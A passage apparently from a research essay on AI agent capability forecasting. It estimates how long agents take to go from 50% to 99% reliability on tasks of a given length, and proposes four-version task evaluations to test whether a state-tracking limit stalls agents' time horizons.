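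Where the state-tracking limit doesn't constrain agents, the delay between 50% and 99% reliability can be roughly estimated. In the original data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. If the 99% horizon also doubles at that rate, and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% success at a given task length about 22 months after reaching 50%, assuming a constant hazard. With Hamilton's Weibull curve, in which the hazard declines, the delay would be about three years. METR's own curve has a 99% horizon twenty times longer than the Weibull curve's, and gives a delay close to 22 months.

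### Observations that would change the forecast

The clearest evidence that the limit matters would be a time horizon that stops growing on tasks where hidden values are exchanged but keeps growing on other tasks. To test for this, an evaluator could build four versions of each task, varying whether values are overwritten or exchanged and whether the agent has a command that shows the current state. A program would score the final result in every version, so all four would be equally easy to check.

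If horizons doubled every 3.6 months in three of the versions and did not grow in the fourth, the gap would grow tenfold in a year, far more than the factor of 2.3 by which errors in the human times might shift the results. If horizons in all four grew at the same rate, the state-tracking limit would not be the constraint on agents, even if the version with hidden exchanges started from a lower level.

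The cause of a stall would still be unknown. If the agents recovered once they wrote down the state after each update, the problem would be their habits, which training could change. If they wrote down every state and still failed, the next thing to check would be their error rate per update. The case for recurrence would be strongest if a recurrent model kept improving on the version where the agents stalled, while a transformer with the same training and token budget did not.

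Evidence against the forecast could also come from tasks where agents can read the state. If agents stopped improving on those tasks, but began to succeed again when the harness showed them the true state before every action, then being able to query the state would not be enough to keep their world models coherent. The obstacle would be that agents don't check the state when they should, which is a failure of judgement that no theorem about circuits predicts.
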